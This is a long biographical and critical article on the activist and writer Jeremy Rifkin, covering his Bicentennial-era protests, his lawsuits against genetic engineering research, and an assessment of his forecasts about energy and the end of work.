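# Jeremy Rifkin: life, books, campaigns and advice to governments

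## Education, early activism and career

Jeremy Rifkin (born 1945) is an American writer, activist and policy adviser. He has written more than twenty books on technology, energy and work, and he founded and still heads the Foundation on Economic Trends, a nonprofit in the Washington area. He became known in the 1980s for the foundation's lawsuits against genetic engineering. *The End of Work* (1995) brought him more readers, and he later advised European governments. In September 2026 he published a book on artificial intelligence. Much of his later writing and advice concerns what he calls the Third Industrial Revolution, an economy built on a single network of renewable energy, digital communication and automated transport.

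Rifkin received a bachelor's degree in economics from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School in 1967 and a master's in international affairs from Tufts University's Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy in 1968. His politics changed at Penn. Hall (2018), *Guerrilla theater…in the guise of red, white, and blue bunting*, a historian's study of Rifkin's first organisation, describes him as a football cheerleader and fraternity man, known for parties, who also became president of the senior class. By Rifkin's later account, in 1966 he saw football players he drank with beating up antiwar demonstrators on campus, and he soon organised a protest defending the demonstrators' free speech. He then led 600 students in opposing the rules on women visiting men's dormitories, which the university relaxed. In 1967 he organised a sit-in against secret research on chemical and biological weapons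 at Penn, a decade before he began campaigning on genetic engineering.

After Tufts he joined VISTA (Volunteers in Service to America), a federal programme that placed volunteers in poor communities, and worked in Bedford-Stuyvesant and East Harlem in New York in 1969. In 1970 and 1971 he coordinated the Citizens Commission of Inquiry, an antiwar group that investigated alleged American war crimes in Southeast Asia.

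### The People's Bicentennial Commission

The United States would turn 200 in July 1976, and a federal agency, the American Revolution Bicentennial Commission, had been planning the celebrations since 1966. Rifkin's People's Bicentennial Commission set out to run a radical alternative. Sources disagree about when it began. *The Peoples Bicentennial Commission*, a Harvard Crimson profile that Christopher Daly wrote nine days after the group's largest rally in April 1975, gives 1970. Kreitner (2026), in *Celebrating America Shouldn't Be Such a Partisan Task*, says it began with a protest in December 1973. Hall cites the group's own history and gives the autumn of 1971. Hall's date is preferable because Rifkin made the case for a people's bicentennial in a left-wing newsletter of November and December 1971, and he had been busy with the war-crimes inquiry until that year.

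Rifkin's argument in that newsletter was mostly about tactics. The New Left, the student and antiwar movement of the 1960s, had come to admire foreign revolutionaries such as Ho Chi Minh and Mao and to treat American symbols as belonging to the enemy. Most Americans therefore found the movement strange and sometimes frightening, and conservatives could dismiss all of it as un-American. Rifkin wanted a "Red, White and Blue Left" that would claim Sam Adams and Tom Paine and present large corporations as the modern King George III.

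The group's economic programme was more radical than its costumes. Rifkin argued that political democracy could not last without what he called economic democracy. Daly reports that he supported this by saying that one per cent of adults owned 72 per cent of corporate stock and that the 200 largest corporations controlled two thirds of American manufacturing assets. The group's Declaration of Economic Independence rewrote the 1776 text to call for breaking the corporations into smaller enterprises that workers and local communities would own and control together. Daly thought this looked like "socialism without the European terminology", which seems fair.

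The Commission first had a real impact in 1972, with leaked papers showing that President Nixon's appointees at the federal agency hoped to use the anniversary to benefit his party and were discussing commemorative products with companies. The Washington Post published the papers. The agency's director and chairman left within months, and Congress replaced the agency in 1973.

On 16 December 1973, the 200th anniversary of the Boston Tea Party, the city staged a re-enactment with crates of tea and a replica of the *Beaver*, one of the original ships. Arab oil producers had begun an embargo in October, and fuel prices were rising. About a thousand people met in Faneuil Hall, with about a thousand more outside, and marched to the harbour chanting against Nixon, Exxon and ITT. As the last official crate went over the side, the Commission's boats came out from under the Congress Street bridge.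 The protesters boarded the ship, threw oil barrels marked "Texaco" into the water and held up signs calling for Nixon's impeachment.

The group had arranged the counter-performance in advance with Boston 200, the city's bicentennial office, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Dump the Oil* (1973), although later accounts tend to describe a seizure of the ship. A companion report in The Harvard Crimson (1973) put the crowd at more than 10,000, the largest demonstration in the Boston area for almost two years, and said that only a small part of it had come for the official show. The Commission's newspaper claimed 20,000, and Hall accepts that it may have reached 25,000.

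Calvin Trillin, who covered the day for The New Yorker in January 1974, called what he saw "parallelism". According to the History News Network, other groups interrupted the Commission's performance with their own. The National Organization for Women had signs about taxation without equal rights, other marchers proclaimed a "Gay American Revolution", and the Boston Indian Council also protested. A weakness of Rifkin's method was that anyone with a grievance could find a parallel with 1776, and the parallel alone gave onlookers no reason to favor one grievance over another.

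The Concord protest of April 1975 was bigger and less orderly. President Gerald Ford was due at the Old North Bridge on the morning of 19 April to mark 200 years since the first battles of the Revolution. The Bennington Banner reported that the National Park Service had given the Commission a permit for a rally of up to 25,000 people from midnight to 5 a.m., and that closer to 40,000 were expected. About 40,000 came on a cold, wet night to hear folk singers, readings from the founders and a 92-year-old suffragist who said the country had betrayed the principles of the Revolution. People had driven in from across New England in thousands of vehicles, imitating Paul Revere's ride to warn that big business was coming.

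When Ford spoke, the crowd across the river booed him and chanted "Jobs not speeches". A handful waded into the water with a large American flag until police forced them back. The White House's *President's Visit to New Hampshire and Massachusetts* (1975), a folder of schedules, briefings and speech texts now in the Ford Library, includes a schedule that gave Ford five minutes, from 10:00 to 10:05. The press office timed the speech from 9:54 to 10:03, so he started early and spoke for nine minutes. The hecklers embarrassed him in front of the television cameras but did not drive him off the platform, and the official text of his remarks has no reply to them.

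It is unclear how many in the crowd had come for economic democracy. The radical journalist Andrew Kopkind, writing in The New York Review of Books, described the Commission as "spoken for, if not guided by" Rifkin, and judged that most people at Concord were there for a good time. Nick Nyhart, a volunteer in the Boston office, partly conceded the point to Daly. He reasoned that if 50,000 people came, 20,000 of them got drunk or stoned and passed out in the first hour, and one in ten of the rest listened, the group had still reached 3,000 people who had known nothing about it the day before.

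Sources disagree about Rifkin's role in the group. Daly calls him its founder, Hall calls him a co-founder and its most prominent spokesman, and The Michigan Daily (1974) introduced him as one of eight national coordinators. In March 1976 two witnesses before a Senate internal security subcommittee claimed that the group was really the work of John Rossen, a former Communist organiser from Chicago. From 1969 Rossen had written pamphlets arguing for a "New Patriotism", socialist in content and nationalist in form, and in 1973 he and Rifkin published a book together. The subcommittee was hostile and called nobody from the Commission, and Rossen denied any part in founding the group. But his pamphlets began two years before Rifkin's newsletter article, so the central idea was probably not Rifkin's alone.

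The Commission's money came at first from foundations and later mostly from book contracts with commercial publishers. Daly found only ten people on the payroll, and Rifkin reportedly took home $85 a week. By 1976 the group counted 20,000 paying members and some 75 local affiliates. It then offered $25,000 for information leading to the arrest of the head of any Fortune 500 company, and wrote to executives' secretaries and wives asking for it. Kalikin (2026), in *Off the Shelf*, a piece for the DC History Center, says the stunt badly damaged the group's reputation. The Commission had planned a rally of up to 250,000 people in Washington for 4 July 1976, but Kalikin puts the turnout at 5,000 and other accounts put it at 10,000 to 15,000.

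### The Foundation on Economic Trends and the pension book

Nyhart had told Daly in 1975 that on the day after the Bicentennial the group would have to change its name or put its energies into another organisation. It changed its name, according to a footnote in the online version of Hall's article (2016). In 1977 Rifkin and Ted Howard, who had been the Commission's co-director, founded the Foundation on Economic Trends. When the Supreme Court considered in 1980 whether a company could patent a genetically engineered bacterium, Rifkin's office filed its brief as the People's Business Commission. The initials, the people and the timing suggest that this was the Bicentennial Commission under its new name, and that Rifkin used both its name and the Foundation's for about three years. After that he mainly used the Foundation's.

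The Foundation studies how new technologies and economic trends affect society and the environment, and campaigns on its findings. It uses lawsuits, public education, coalitions with other groups and local organising. Utne Reader's *Jeremy Rifkin* (1995) also lists testimony before congressional committees. The Foundation differs from the Commission mainly in where it campaigns. Although a rally of 5,000 is easy to ignore, a court or federal agency has to answer a well-drafted complaint even if few people support it.

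Rifkin returned to his earlier programme of economic democracy in *The North Will Rise Again: Pensions, Politics and Power in the 1980s* (1978), written with Randy Barber. They pointed out that pension funds had become one of the largest pools of capital in the country. The money was deferred wages, so in a sense it belonged to the workers, but banks and other financial managers controlled it and invested much of it in companies that avoided unions or were moving plants out of the industrial North. Union members were thus financing the loss of their own jobs. Rifkin and Barber proposed that unions, and the northern states with their public employees' funds, take control of the investments and direct them to firms and regions that served their members.

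This proposal was modest compared with the Declaration of Economic Independence, because it relied on the ownership that workers already had on paper and needed no new ownership of industry. The obvious obstacle was federal law, which since 1974 has required the trustees of private pension funds to act solely in the interest of the people who will draw the pensions. A trustee who accepts a lower return to save a factory may be helping today's workers at the expense of retired ones, and how far such funds may pursue social goals is still disputed.

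Some biographies credit the book with helping to start socially responsible investment, which means choosing investments for their social effects as well as their returns, and with laying the basis for today's environmental, social and governance standards. The evidence usually cited is a law review article from New York University, which supports a narrower claim. It says that the idea had long interested only special interest groups and "achieved widespread attention in 1978 with the publication" of the book. On that reading, Rifkin and Barber publicised an existing idea and brought it to the unions.

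### The Wharton post and the trouble with biographies

From the mid-1990s Rifkin taught for many years at Wharton, the leading business school where he had taken his first degree, and nearly every biographical note mentions it. He taught in executive education, which offers working managers short courses that are often paid for by their companies and don't lead to a degree. The post was not a professorship in economics. A profile in Wharton Alumni Magazine from about 2007 calls him a "fellow and lecturer" in the Advanced Management Program and describes a class he had just given to car industry executives.

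Sources differ on when Rifkin taught there. The magazine says he began in 1994, while the Foundation on Economic Trends' *Jeremy Rifkin*, the biography on his own site, gives 1995 to 2016. The American Academy in Berlin, where he was a visitor in 2010 and 2014, still describes him as "a senior lecturer", which was true when he visited but is now misleading. Other biographies also still say that he has taught there since 1995. The one-year difference in start dates hardly matters, but Rifkin's own site deserves credit for including an end date when other biographies still present the post as current.

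The number of his books is a better test because it can be checked by counting. The magazine counted 17 in about 2007. Three more had appeared by 2014, and Rifkin's site calls that year's *The Zero Marginal Cost Society* his twentieth. Books followed in 2019, 2022 and 2024, and his book on AI brings the total to 24. The same site gives the total as 22, although it lists the 2024 book, *Planet Aqua*, which is the 23rd. Presumably someone added the title without updating the total. The Observatory's *Jeremy Rifkin* gives a total of 24, but its list stops at *Planet Aqua*.

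Apart from that number, the Observatory's text matches the one on Rifkin's site almost word for word, including the newspaper quotations, so it does not independently confirm the site's claims, including those about his influence. Independent accounts also contain mistakes. Wharton's magazine says he helped organise the "1968 March on the Pentagon", but the march took place in October 1967.

Rifkin's self-written biography agrees well with 1970s newspapers and the work of historians on his degrees and book titles. It is much less reliable on his importance. According to his site, a 2015 survey for The Huffington Post ranked him 123rd among the world's most influential voices and among the top ten economic thinkers. ZNetwork's *Jeremy Rifkin* repeats the top-ten ranking but omits the 123rd place.

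## Lawsuits and campaigns against genetic engineering

Rifkin turned to genetic engineering in 1977, four years after researchers learned to make recombinant DNA by splicing DNA from one organism into the DNA of an unrelated one. In *Who Should Play God?* (1977), he and Ted Howard argued that the technique would bring back eugenics, this time through medicine and the market, and that a few scientists and companies were making choices that everyone should have a say in. That March, members of Rifkin's group interrupted a National Academy of Sciences forum on the research by singing "We shall not be cloned". The protest resembled Rifkin's street theatre of the Bicentennial years and did not stop any experiments.

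Scientists raised concerns about genetic engineering before Rifkin did. Pendorf (1985), in *Regulating the Environmental Release of Genetically Engineered Organisms*, recounts that Paul Berg of Stanford planned in 1971 to put DNA from an animal tumour virus into a virus that infects a common human gut bacterium. He gave up the plan after a cancer researcher warned him that an escape might spread cancer. In 1974, Berg and others publicly asked for a pause in the riskiest work, and in 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on containment rules. The scientists became less worried as evidence came in, but Rifkin remained opposed. He objected to the aim of the research as well as its hazards, and evidence of safety could not resolve the first objection.

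His first legal attempt was the 1980 brief in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*. Ananda Chakrabarty, a General Electric scientist, had engineered a bacterium to break down crude oil, and the patent office had refused to let him patent the organism itself. Rifkin's group, the People's Business Commission, supported the patent office, arguing that patent law did not cover engineered organisms and warning of the dangers of the research. The Supreme Court allowed the patent by 5 to 4. Chief Justice Warren Burger called the warnings a "gruesome parade of horribles" and left them to Congress. He distinguished between products of nature and human inventions, whether living or not. The four dissenters relied on earlier plant patent laws and did not adopt Rifkin's predictions.

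### The frost bacteria

The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, gave him a better opportunity. Before any major action that would significantly affect the environment, a federal agency must write an environmental impact statement, a detailed study of the expected effects and the alternatives. An agency that expects no significant effect can skip the full statement, but it must normally publish an environmental assessment, a short document with enough evidence and analysis to support that finding. The act does not dictate the agency's decision, so the agency may go ahead with a harmful project once it has properly studied the harm. A plaintiff can therefore win without proving any danger, but the agency may approve the same project a year later.

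The National Institutes of Health (NIH) regulated recombinant DNA work at the institutions it funded. Its 1976 guidelines banned the deliberate release of engineered organisms outdoors. In 1978 the NIH gave its director the power to waive the ban, and he suggested that clear standards for waivers might follow. The D.C. Circuit noted in *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985) that these standards never appeared. The director approved field tests of corn from Stanford in 1981 and of tomato and tobacco plants from Cornell in April 1983, but technical problems stopped both.

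In September 1982, Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos of the University of California at Berkeley submitted the application that led to the lawsuit. Some common bacteria that live on leaves help ice crystals form. Lindow and Panopoulos had altered such bacteria to prevent this and wanted to put them on potatoes, tomatoes and beans, hoping they would crowd out the natural kind and reduce frost damage. Pendorf puts the cost of frost damage to sensitive crops at $1 billion to $3 billion a year.

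Members of NIH's advisory committee of scientists and others raised concerns about the number of sites, the limited information and possible effects on rainfall. In October 1982 they recommended approval by seven votes to five, with two abstentions, but the director held the application back. Lindow and Panopoulos then cut the test from six sites to one. The committee approved the new version 19 to 0 in April 1983, and the director gave final approval on 1 June. NIH had invited the public to comment on the original proposal but received no comments.

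The Foundation on Economic Trends sued in September, along with Rifkin, two other environmental groups and the animal welfare advocate Michael W. Fox. The case carries the name of Margaret Heckler, then the cabinet secretary responsible for NIH.

Judge John Sirica of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, known for the Watergate trials, granted a preliminary injunction on 16 May 1984, nine days before the test was due to begin. To halt the test until a full trial, the plaintiffs had only to show that they would probably win, that waiting would do them irreparable harm, and that the balance of other interests favoured a halt. All sides agreed that NIH had produced neither an impact statement nor an environmental assessment for the experiment. The university called the demand for one a "fit of formalism", since experts had reviewed the proposal twice. In *Foundation on Economic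 Trends v. Heckler* (1984), Sirica replied that NIH had no written criteria and had not begun to describe the risk. The plaintiffs' lawyer had pointed out that nobody seemed to have asked whether it was wise to test on potatoes in a potato-growing district.

Sirica stopped the Berkeley test and barred NIH from approving any other release at the institutions it funded. His order did not cover private companies, because they sent their plans to NIH voluntarily and it had no authority over them. The order stunned NIH and many scientists, according to Pendorf. Florida's agriculture commissioner, whose citrus growers had just suffered heavy losses in a Christmas freeze, called the opponents of the bacterium "Luddites".

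On 27 February 1985 the D.C. Circuit upheld the ban on the Berkeley experiment. NIH and the university argued that the committee's review amounted to an environmental assessment. Judge J. Skelly Wright searched the record for discussion of dispersal, the possibility that the bacteria would leave the field, which NIH had named as a hazard of engineered organisms in its 1977 impact statement. He found one sentence in the committee's minutes, in which the committee conceded that insects or wind might carry some bacteria away but added that few live cells would travel and that natural processes would limit their survival. The sentence came almost word for word from the applicants' proposal and did not address what the bacteria might do after they spread.

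The university's best argument was that bacteria without the frost-triggering ability already lived in nature and had done no harm. But Lindow and Panopoulos had recommended their engineered bacteria as more stable and more competitive than chemically produced mutants, and the university conceded that natural strains were probably less competitive too. The competitiveness that would make the treatment work might also let the bacteria spread. Kimball (1985), in *Deliberate Release of Genetically Altered Frost Inhibiting Bacteria*, supported the ruling and compared the problem to imported species. An accidentally introduced fungus had wiped out the American chestnut as a forest tree, while the net damage done by the notorious gypsy moth was still unclear. She thought nobody could know in advance which of these an engineered organism would resemble, so the question had to be investigated.

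The appeal judges lifted Sirica's wider ban, so NIH could approve other releases if it assessed each one properly. It did not yet have to write a general impact statement covering all of them, but it had to consider whether it should.

Judge George MacKinnon agreed with the outcome but harshly criticized the Foundation for ignoring NIH's invitation to comment and then suing. A timely objection would probably have produced an answer and a better record. He warned that it would be a "national catastrophe" if delays caused by lawsuits crippled the new science. His complaint about timing is fair. Wright answered that NIH had known about dispersal all along and could not claim surprise, and that the government's daily register of notices was never meant to shut out people who fail to read it.

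No judge in the case found the bacteria dangerous. Sirica wrote that his court had no "desire, authority, or competence" to speculate about the hazards, and he cited *Chakrabarty*, the case Rifkin had lost, on the limits of its competence. MacKinnon understood why scientists thought the experiment posed no risk, but even he wanted the environmental questions set out in one document, where outsiders could check them.

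### Defeats in court

By the time of the appeal ruling, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had begun reviewing outdoor tests of engineered microbes as pesticides. Its first reviews, in August 1984, followed a request from several plaintiffs in the lawsuit against NIH. One applicant was Advanced Genetic Sciences, a California company that had its own frost bacteria.

The EPA did much of what NIH had left undone. Its staff asked the company for more data on how well the bacteria competed, which plants they could colonise and whether they caused disease. Five university scientists checked the staff's conclusions. This time the Foundation sent comments, including a concern that the bacteria might affect rainfall, since natural strains may help ice form in clouds. EPA staff contacted the scientists the Foundation had cited, consulted other meteorologists and answered in writing. On 14 November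 1985 the agency permitted a test on a fifth of an acre in Monterey County, and the Foundation sued the same day.

The foundation lost the first round, *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia on 6 March 1986. Judge Thomas Hogan held that the EPA's procedure was functionally equivalent to what the National Environmental Policy Act required, and that courts should defer most to an agency when it makes predictions at the frontier of science. He refused an injunction but postponed a final ruling on the permit. The case shows the limit of the *Heckler* victory but also some of its effect, because the plaintiffs had helped bring about the kind of review that Hogan now found sufficient.

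The test still did not go ahead that spring. Monterey County had passed a temporary ban, and the EPA was investigating press reports that the company had already tried the bacteria outdoors. The company had in fact injected them into trees on the roof of its Oakland building. The EPA fined the company and suspended the permit.

In April 1987 the company sprayed the bacteria on strawberry plants in an open field at Brentwood, California, and a few days later Lindow's team planted treated potatoes at Tulelake. The lawsuits and the reviews that followed them had delayed the Berkeley test by about three years. Vandals uprooted plants at both sites. The bacteria reduced frost damage, monitoring found little spread beyond the plots, and nobody found ecological harm. These results did not support Rifkin's warnings, though two small, closely watched plots could not show what spraying whole farming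 regions every year would do. The company never brought its product to market.

Other cases failed because the plaintiffs could not show standing, meaning a personal injury that a court can remedy. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986) summarises a second suit against the EPA, over its refusal to make companies prove that they could pay for any damage their engineered pesticides caused. Rifkin claimed that this refusal injured his own use and enjoyment of the country's environment, and the court disagreed. In January 1988, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Lyng* (1988), the Foundation also lost a challenge to a gene-altered vaccine against pseudorabies, an animal disease, for lack of standing. These losses are weak evidence that he was wrong about the science, since the courts did not rule on it.

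The Foundation won part of a case against the Army over a planned laboratory at Dugway, Utah, for testing airborne germs and toxins. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Weinberger* (1985), the court found the Army's environmental assessment of the building work inadequate, but it did not require an impact statement for possible tests of engineered material there.

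The Foundation's broadest lawsuit against NIH failed in October 1989. The Foundation wanted to stop three kinds of research until NIH updated its 1977 impact statement: copying cancer-causing genes in bacteria, putting HIV into human cell lines that it does not normally infect, and breeding mice that carried the virus's DNA. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Bowen*, Judge George Revercomb of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found it reasonable for NIH to continue. He wrote that a new impact statement for every new project would be "oppressively burdensome", and that NIH's experts had concluded from years of research with little or no environmental harm that the early fears were overstated.

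The mice were the most alarming part of the suit. NIH answered that it kept them in sealed boxes with built-in gloves, inside an area surrounded by a tank of bleach, in a laboratory with mousetraps. It had also blinded them so that any escaped mouse would fare badly in the wild. Revercomb did not fully accept the government's argument that laboratory animals can have no environmental impact, but he noted that NIH was already writing an environmental assessment of such work. Rifkin lost the case, but Revercomb, citing *Heckler*, treated as settled a rule that Rifkin had helped to establish, that the environmental policy act applies when NIH approves recombinant DNA experiments.

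Six days later he lost in court over a different technology. Galileo, a NASA probe to Jupiter, drew its electricity from the heat of decaying plutonium, and a space shuttle was to carry it into orbit less than four years after the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported that the Foundation and two other groups had sued in late September, arguing that a launch accident could spread plutonium over a populated part of Florida. The approach that had worked against NIH was of little use here, because NASA had published its *Final Environmental Impact Statement for the Galileo Mission* (1989) in May.

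The plaintiffs tried to show that officials were hiding a separate safety report. The Los Angeles Times' *Beverly Hills Youth Plays Key Role in Launch Battle* reports that some of their evidence came from a 19-year-old congressional intern whom NASA had mistaken for an aide and allowed to take notes. The notes quoted an official as saying that the report would stay classified until launch approval so that the public and press could not influence the decision. The official swore that the quotation was false. On 10 October a federal judge refused to halt the launch, and the shuttle took off eight days later.

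The groups then extended the suit to Ulysses, a plutonium-powered probe to the sun, and to Galileo's two planned passes near Earth, according to the anti-nuclear network WISE International. In October 1990 Judge Oliver Gasch also cleared the Ulysses launch, ruling that the protesters had not shown it could contaminate much of the East Coast (Los Angeles Times, 1990). Both missions went safely, as one would expect with a small risk, whether or not NASA had estimated it correctly.

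### The scientists' case and the later campaigns

Many biologists objected to Rifkin's books at least as much as to his lawsuits. *Algeny* (1983), whose title plays on alchemy, attacked both biotechnology and Darwin's theory of evolution. Rifkin held that Darwin had merely explained nature in a way that suited nineteenth-century industry, and that the theory was now finished. A summary of *Algeny* on the Foundation on Economic Trends' website calls the decision to develop biotechnology potentially "far more dangerous" than splitting the atom. In *Man-Made Life/Algeny*, a review for the Catholic magazine Commonweal, Capron thought the only interesting parts of the book were old.

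Stephen Jay Gould, the Harvard palaeontologist, was harsher. In a 1985 review he called *Algeny* anti-intellectual propaganda posing as scholarship, and said that Rifkin did not understand how scientists work. His criticism carries weight because he was not an enthusiast for biotechnology. He shared Rifkin's concern for the integrity of species, and thought it would be bleak if people treated living things as strings of information to rearrange as they pleased, but he did not think possible abuses justified rejecting the whole technology. The two men's concern for species does not depend on *Algeny*'s attack on Darwin, which probably drove away potential allies.

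In December 1989, two months after the defeats over the mice and Galileo, TIME ran a profile of Rifkin headlined "The Most Hated Man in Science". The hostility is understandable, and Rifkin could be a careless writer on evolution, but he was right that NIH had not done its work in the frost bacteria case. Others had the same complaint. In February 1984, three months before Sirica's order, a House subcommittee report had described outdoor releases as a "low probability, high consequence risk", questioned whether NIH's advisers had the expertise to judge them, and recommended a moratorium until the government set up a better review. The D.C. Circuit then found that NIH had completely failed to consider a hazard it had itself identified.

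In the 1990s he tried to reach shoppers as well as judges. The Pure Food Campaign of 1992 demanded labels on all genetically engineered food and signed up more than 1,500 chefs. *Beyond Beef*, published the same year, made an environmental, medical and ethical case against cattle farming. In 1993 a coalition of six environmental groups joined him in a campaign to halve beef consumption, partly because cattle emit methane, a strong greenhouse gas. Americans did not come close to halving their consumption. Congress passed a national labelling law for engineered food in 2016, long after many other groups had taken up the demand.

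In *The Biotech Century* (1998), Rifkin returned to genetics in a more measured tone. In a speech that May, "The BioTech Century" (Rifkin, 1998), he compared recombinant DNA to the discovery of fire: people had always burned, melted and forged dead matter, and could now stitch and edit living matter in the same way. The book warned of cloned animals used as chemical factories and of discrimination against people with unlucky genes. A reviewer in Nature thought Rifkin too equivocal for the book to be the anti-science polemic that the reviewer expected some readers to see in it, and said he seemed to accept that biotechnology was here to stay. The reviewer credited him with drawing attention to real and potential dangers, and said scientific institutions could learn from how well he reached the public. Kirkus Reviews found many of the worries reasonable but faulted Rifkin, who had spent twenty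 years trying to stir up public opposition, for treating the future as already fixed when anger over human cloning was pushing heads of state to act.

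## The books and their forecasts about work, energy and AI

Rifkin's books on energy and work also tend to present the future as certain, but many of their forecasts include dates and numbers, so readers can check them.

### *Entropy* and sunlight

*Entropy* (1980), which Rifkin wrote with Ted Howard, applies the second law of thermodynamics to economic life. Entropy is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread into forms that can do no useful work. Under the second law, it never falls in an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings. Burning a lump of coal can drive a turbine, for example, but the energy ends up as slightly warmer air and water and cannot be used that way again.

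Rifkin and Howard concluded that industrial countries were using up their useful energy and minerals and would ruin themselves unless they learned to live on much less. Doughty (1999), reviewing three of Rifkin's books, quotes their claim that the law "governs everything we do". He enjoyed their step-by-step account of the waste in getting a loaf of white bread to a shop, but thought the hope they offered at the end, in love and self-sacrifice, was "much too little, much too late".

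The economics in Rifkin's *Entropy* came largely from Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, a Romanian-born economist who wrote the book's afterword. His 1971 criticism of economics textbooks holds up well. They showed the economy as a closed circle of production and consumption, but real economies take in concentrated resources and put out waste.

The weak step is applying a law about isolated systems to the Earth, which receives sunlight and radiates heat into space. Plants and people can therefore build up order here while total entropy still rises. The sunlight reaching the planet carries several thousand times as much energy as people use, so the second law doesn't limit consumption to anywhere near its present level. Georgescu-Roegen had a better argument about materials. Using copper scatters it, and sunlight doesn't replace it. He thought this made complete recycling impossible even with unlimited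 energy. Most physicists who have considered the claim reject it as a law of nature, since enough energy can in principle gather scattered matter again, though doing so may be absurdly expensive. The real limits come from cost, land, time and damage to the climate, and can't be worked out from thermodynamics alone. From *The Hydrogen Economy* (2002) onward, Rifkin put much more faith in renewable energy.

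### *The End of Work*

In *The End of Work* (1995), Rifkin predicted technological unemployment, a loss of paid work to machines without enough new work to replace it. He accepted that earlier machines had created jobs as well as destroying them, with new sectors growing as old ones shrank. When farms mechanised, farm workers found jobs in Henry Ford's car plants, and when factories automated in the 1950s and 1960s, many of their workers retrained for offices and shops. Rifkin thought this pattern had ended because computers were now cutting jobs in farming, manufacturing and services at the same time.

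In an interview just after the November 1996 election, Rifkin, the president of the Foundation on Economic Trends, described one new sector, a "knowledge sector" of engineers, scientists, consultants and similar professionals. Even if a whole generation could retrain for it, he said, it would never have enough jobs, because its companies relied on small, highly skilled workforces. In another remark, which the economics site Econlib reproduces, he called such jobs "boutique".

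The book's main figures are in its opening pages, which an Italian schoolbook reprints as *L'impatto della rivoluzione informatica sull'organizzazione delle imprese* (Rifkin, 2012). Rifkin wrote that more than 75 per cent of workers in most industrial countries did simple repetitive tasks, and that machines could do many or most of these. In the United States, this put more than 90 million of 124 million workers potentially at risk. The 90 million figure appears to be calculated from the 75 per cent figure, since 75 per cent of 124 million is 93 million, so it adds no further evidence. He also wrote that fewer than 5 per cent of companies worldwide had begun to adapt to the new machines. He concluded that unprecedented mass unemployment was almost inevitable in the coming decades, and that mass work in the market economy would probably disappear from nearly all industrial countries within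 the next century.

A machine that can do a job will replace a worker only if it is cheaper and customers accept it. To show that machines were actually replacing workers, Rifkin relied heavily on layoffs: 17,000 jobs at the telephone company GTE, 9,000 at a Los Angeles bank, and more than 5,000, or 30 per cent of the staff, at a Swedish food cooperative. But layoff figures leave out hiring. FEE, a free-market think tank, replied that the American economy had lost 14 million jobs since 1991 and created 15.5 million.

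Rifkin also thought that job losses would cause more job losses, because unemployed people cannot buy what the machines produce. An online excerpt, *The End of Work* (Rifkin, 2011), gives the 1920s as a precedent. Businesses used advertising to persuade thrifty Americans to want more goods, but most employers kept the gains from higher productivity instead of raising wages, and the boom ended in the Depression. In 1995, in Mother Jones' *Will there be a job for me in the new Information Age?*, he warned businesses of a second danger, drawing on the argument of his 1978 book on pensions. Pension funds owned more than a third of corporate shares, so employers who replaced staff with temporary workers without pensions were shrinking their own source of capital.

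In the same article he reported an objection from Laura Tyson, then head of President Clinton's National Economic Council. She pointed out that the car had destroyed jobs in the buggy trade but created many more on assembly lines. Rifkin called the argument compelling but replied that new products would come from factories with almost no workers. His reply leaves out the restaurant meals, nursing and other services that people buy when goods become cheaper.

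### The remedies

Rifkin's first remedy was a 30-hour week. In *Worldwide Unemployment Crisis, Warns Expert* (Khor, 1994), an interview given while he was still preparing the book, he said he wanted hourly pay to rise as hours fell, though average pay might not. To employers who said they could not afford this, he cited Hewlett-Packard in France and BMW in Germany, which had shortened the week without cutting weekly pay. In return, their workers accepted shifts so expensive plants could run around the clock. France later cut its legal working week from 39 hours to 35, starting with larger firms in 2000, and economists still disagree about how many jobs this created.

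The second remedy was paid work in the "third sector", the charities, clubs, churches and community groups that belong to neither business nor government. Volunteers would receive tax deductions, and unemployed people who took part would receive a "social wage". Rifkin proposed to pay for this by cutting military spending and taxing nonessential goods.

In *What is Wrong with this Picture?* (1995), Bob Black, an anarchist writer who wanted to abolish work altogether, found a contradiction here. He asked why automation should empty the for-profit sector of workers but leave nonprofits short of staff. If communities have that much work to do and the government pays people to do it, then work has not ended. Rifkin gave his best answer in the 1996 interview. He said that a teacher looking after 30 children in a daycare centre was doing work too complicated for any twenty-first-century technology,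 while machines would take over much of what lawyers and architects do. This is a real reason to expect automation to affect the two kinds of work differently, but on that view the book's title is an overstatement.

Doughty, drawing on the economic journalist Doug Henwood, raised a left-wing concern that a forecast of inevitable job loss would encourage people to give up, when unions and voters might still contest how employers used the machines.

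### Jobs since 1995

Rifkin's short-range forecasts mostly failed. In the Mother Jones article he expected a deep recession by the 1996 election, but the economy kept growing until 2001. Unemployment fell to 4 per cent in 2000 while productivity rose unusually fast, the opposite of what his argument implied. In 1996 he told secretaries, bank tellers, librarians and shop workers that their jobs would probably be gone in five years. Retailers employed more people in 2001 than in 1996.

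He also expected traditional assembly-line work to occupy less than 2 per cent of the world's workforce by 2020. Green Left's *Capitalism without work?* reports that the book quotes a bolder forecast from an international metalworkers' federation, that within 30 years 2 per cent of the labour force might be enough to make all the goods the world needed. Both dates have passed, and manufacturing still employs about one in seven workers worldwide, though many of them are not on assembly lines. Rifkin was right about the direction in the United States, where factories employ a much smaller share of workers than in 1995.

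The official US unemployment rate averaged 5.6 per cent in 1995. It reached 10 per cent in October 2009 and 14.8 per cent in April 2020, and fell after each peak. HRD America reported in December 2026 that the rate was 4.0 per cent in November, although payrolls fell by 6,000 jobs.

Rifkin distrusted the official unemployment rate because it leaves out people who have given up looking for work. In 1996, when the official rate was 5.4 per cent, he put real unemployment at 13.5 per cent. The broadest official measure, which includes many discouraged workers and part-time workers who want full-time work but cannot find it, was then below 10 per cent.

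Participation, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one, is a better test of his point. It fell from 66.6 per cent in 1995 to a little over 62 per cent in 2025, but much of the fall reflects an ageing population. Among people aged 25 to 54, participation was about 83.5 per cent in both years. Participation among men in that age group did fall, from nearly 92 per cent to a little over 89, but it had been falling since the 1950s. The total number of Americans in work rose from about 125 million to more than 160 million over the same period.

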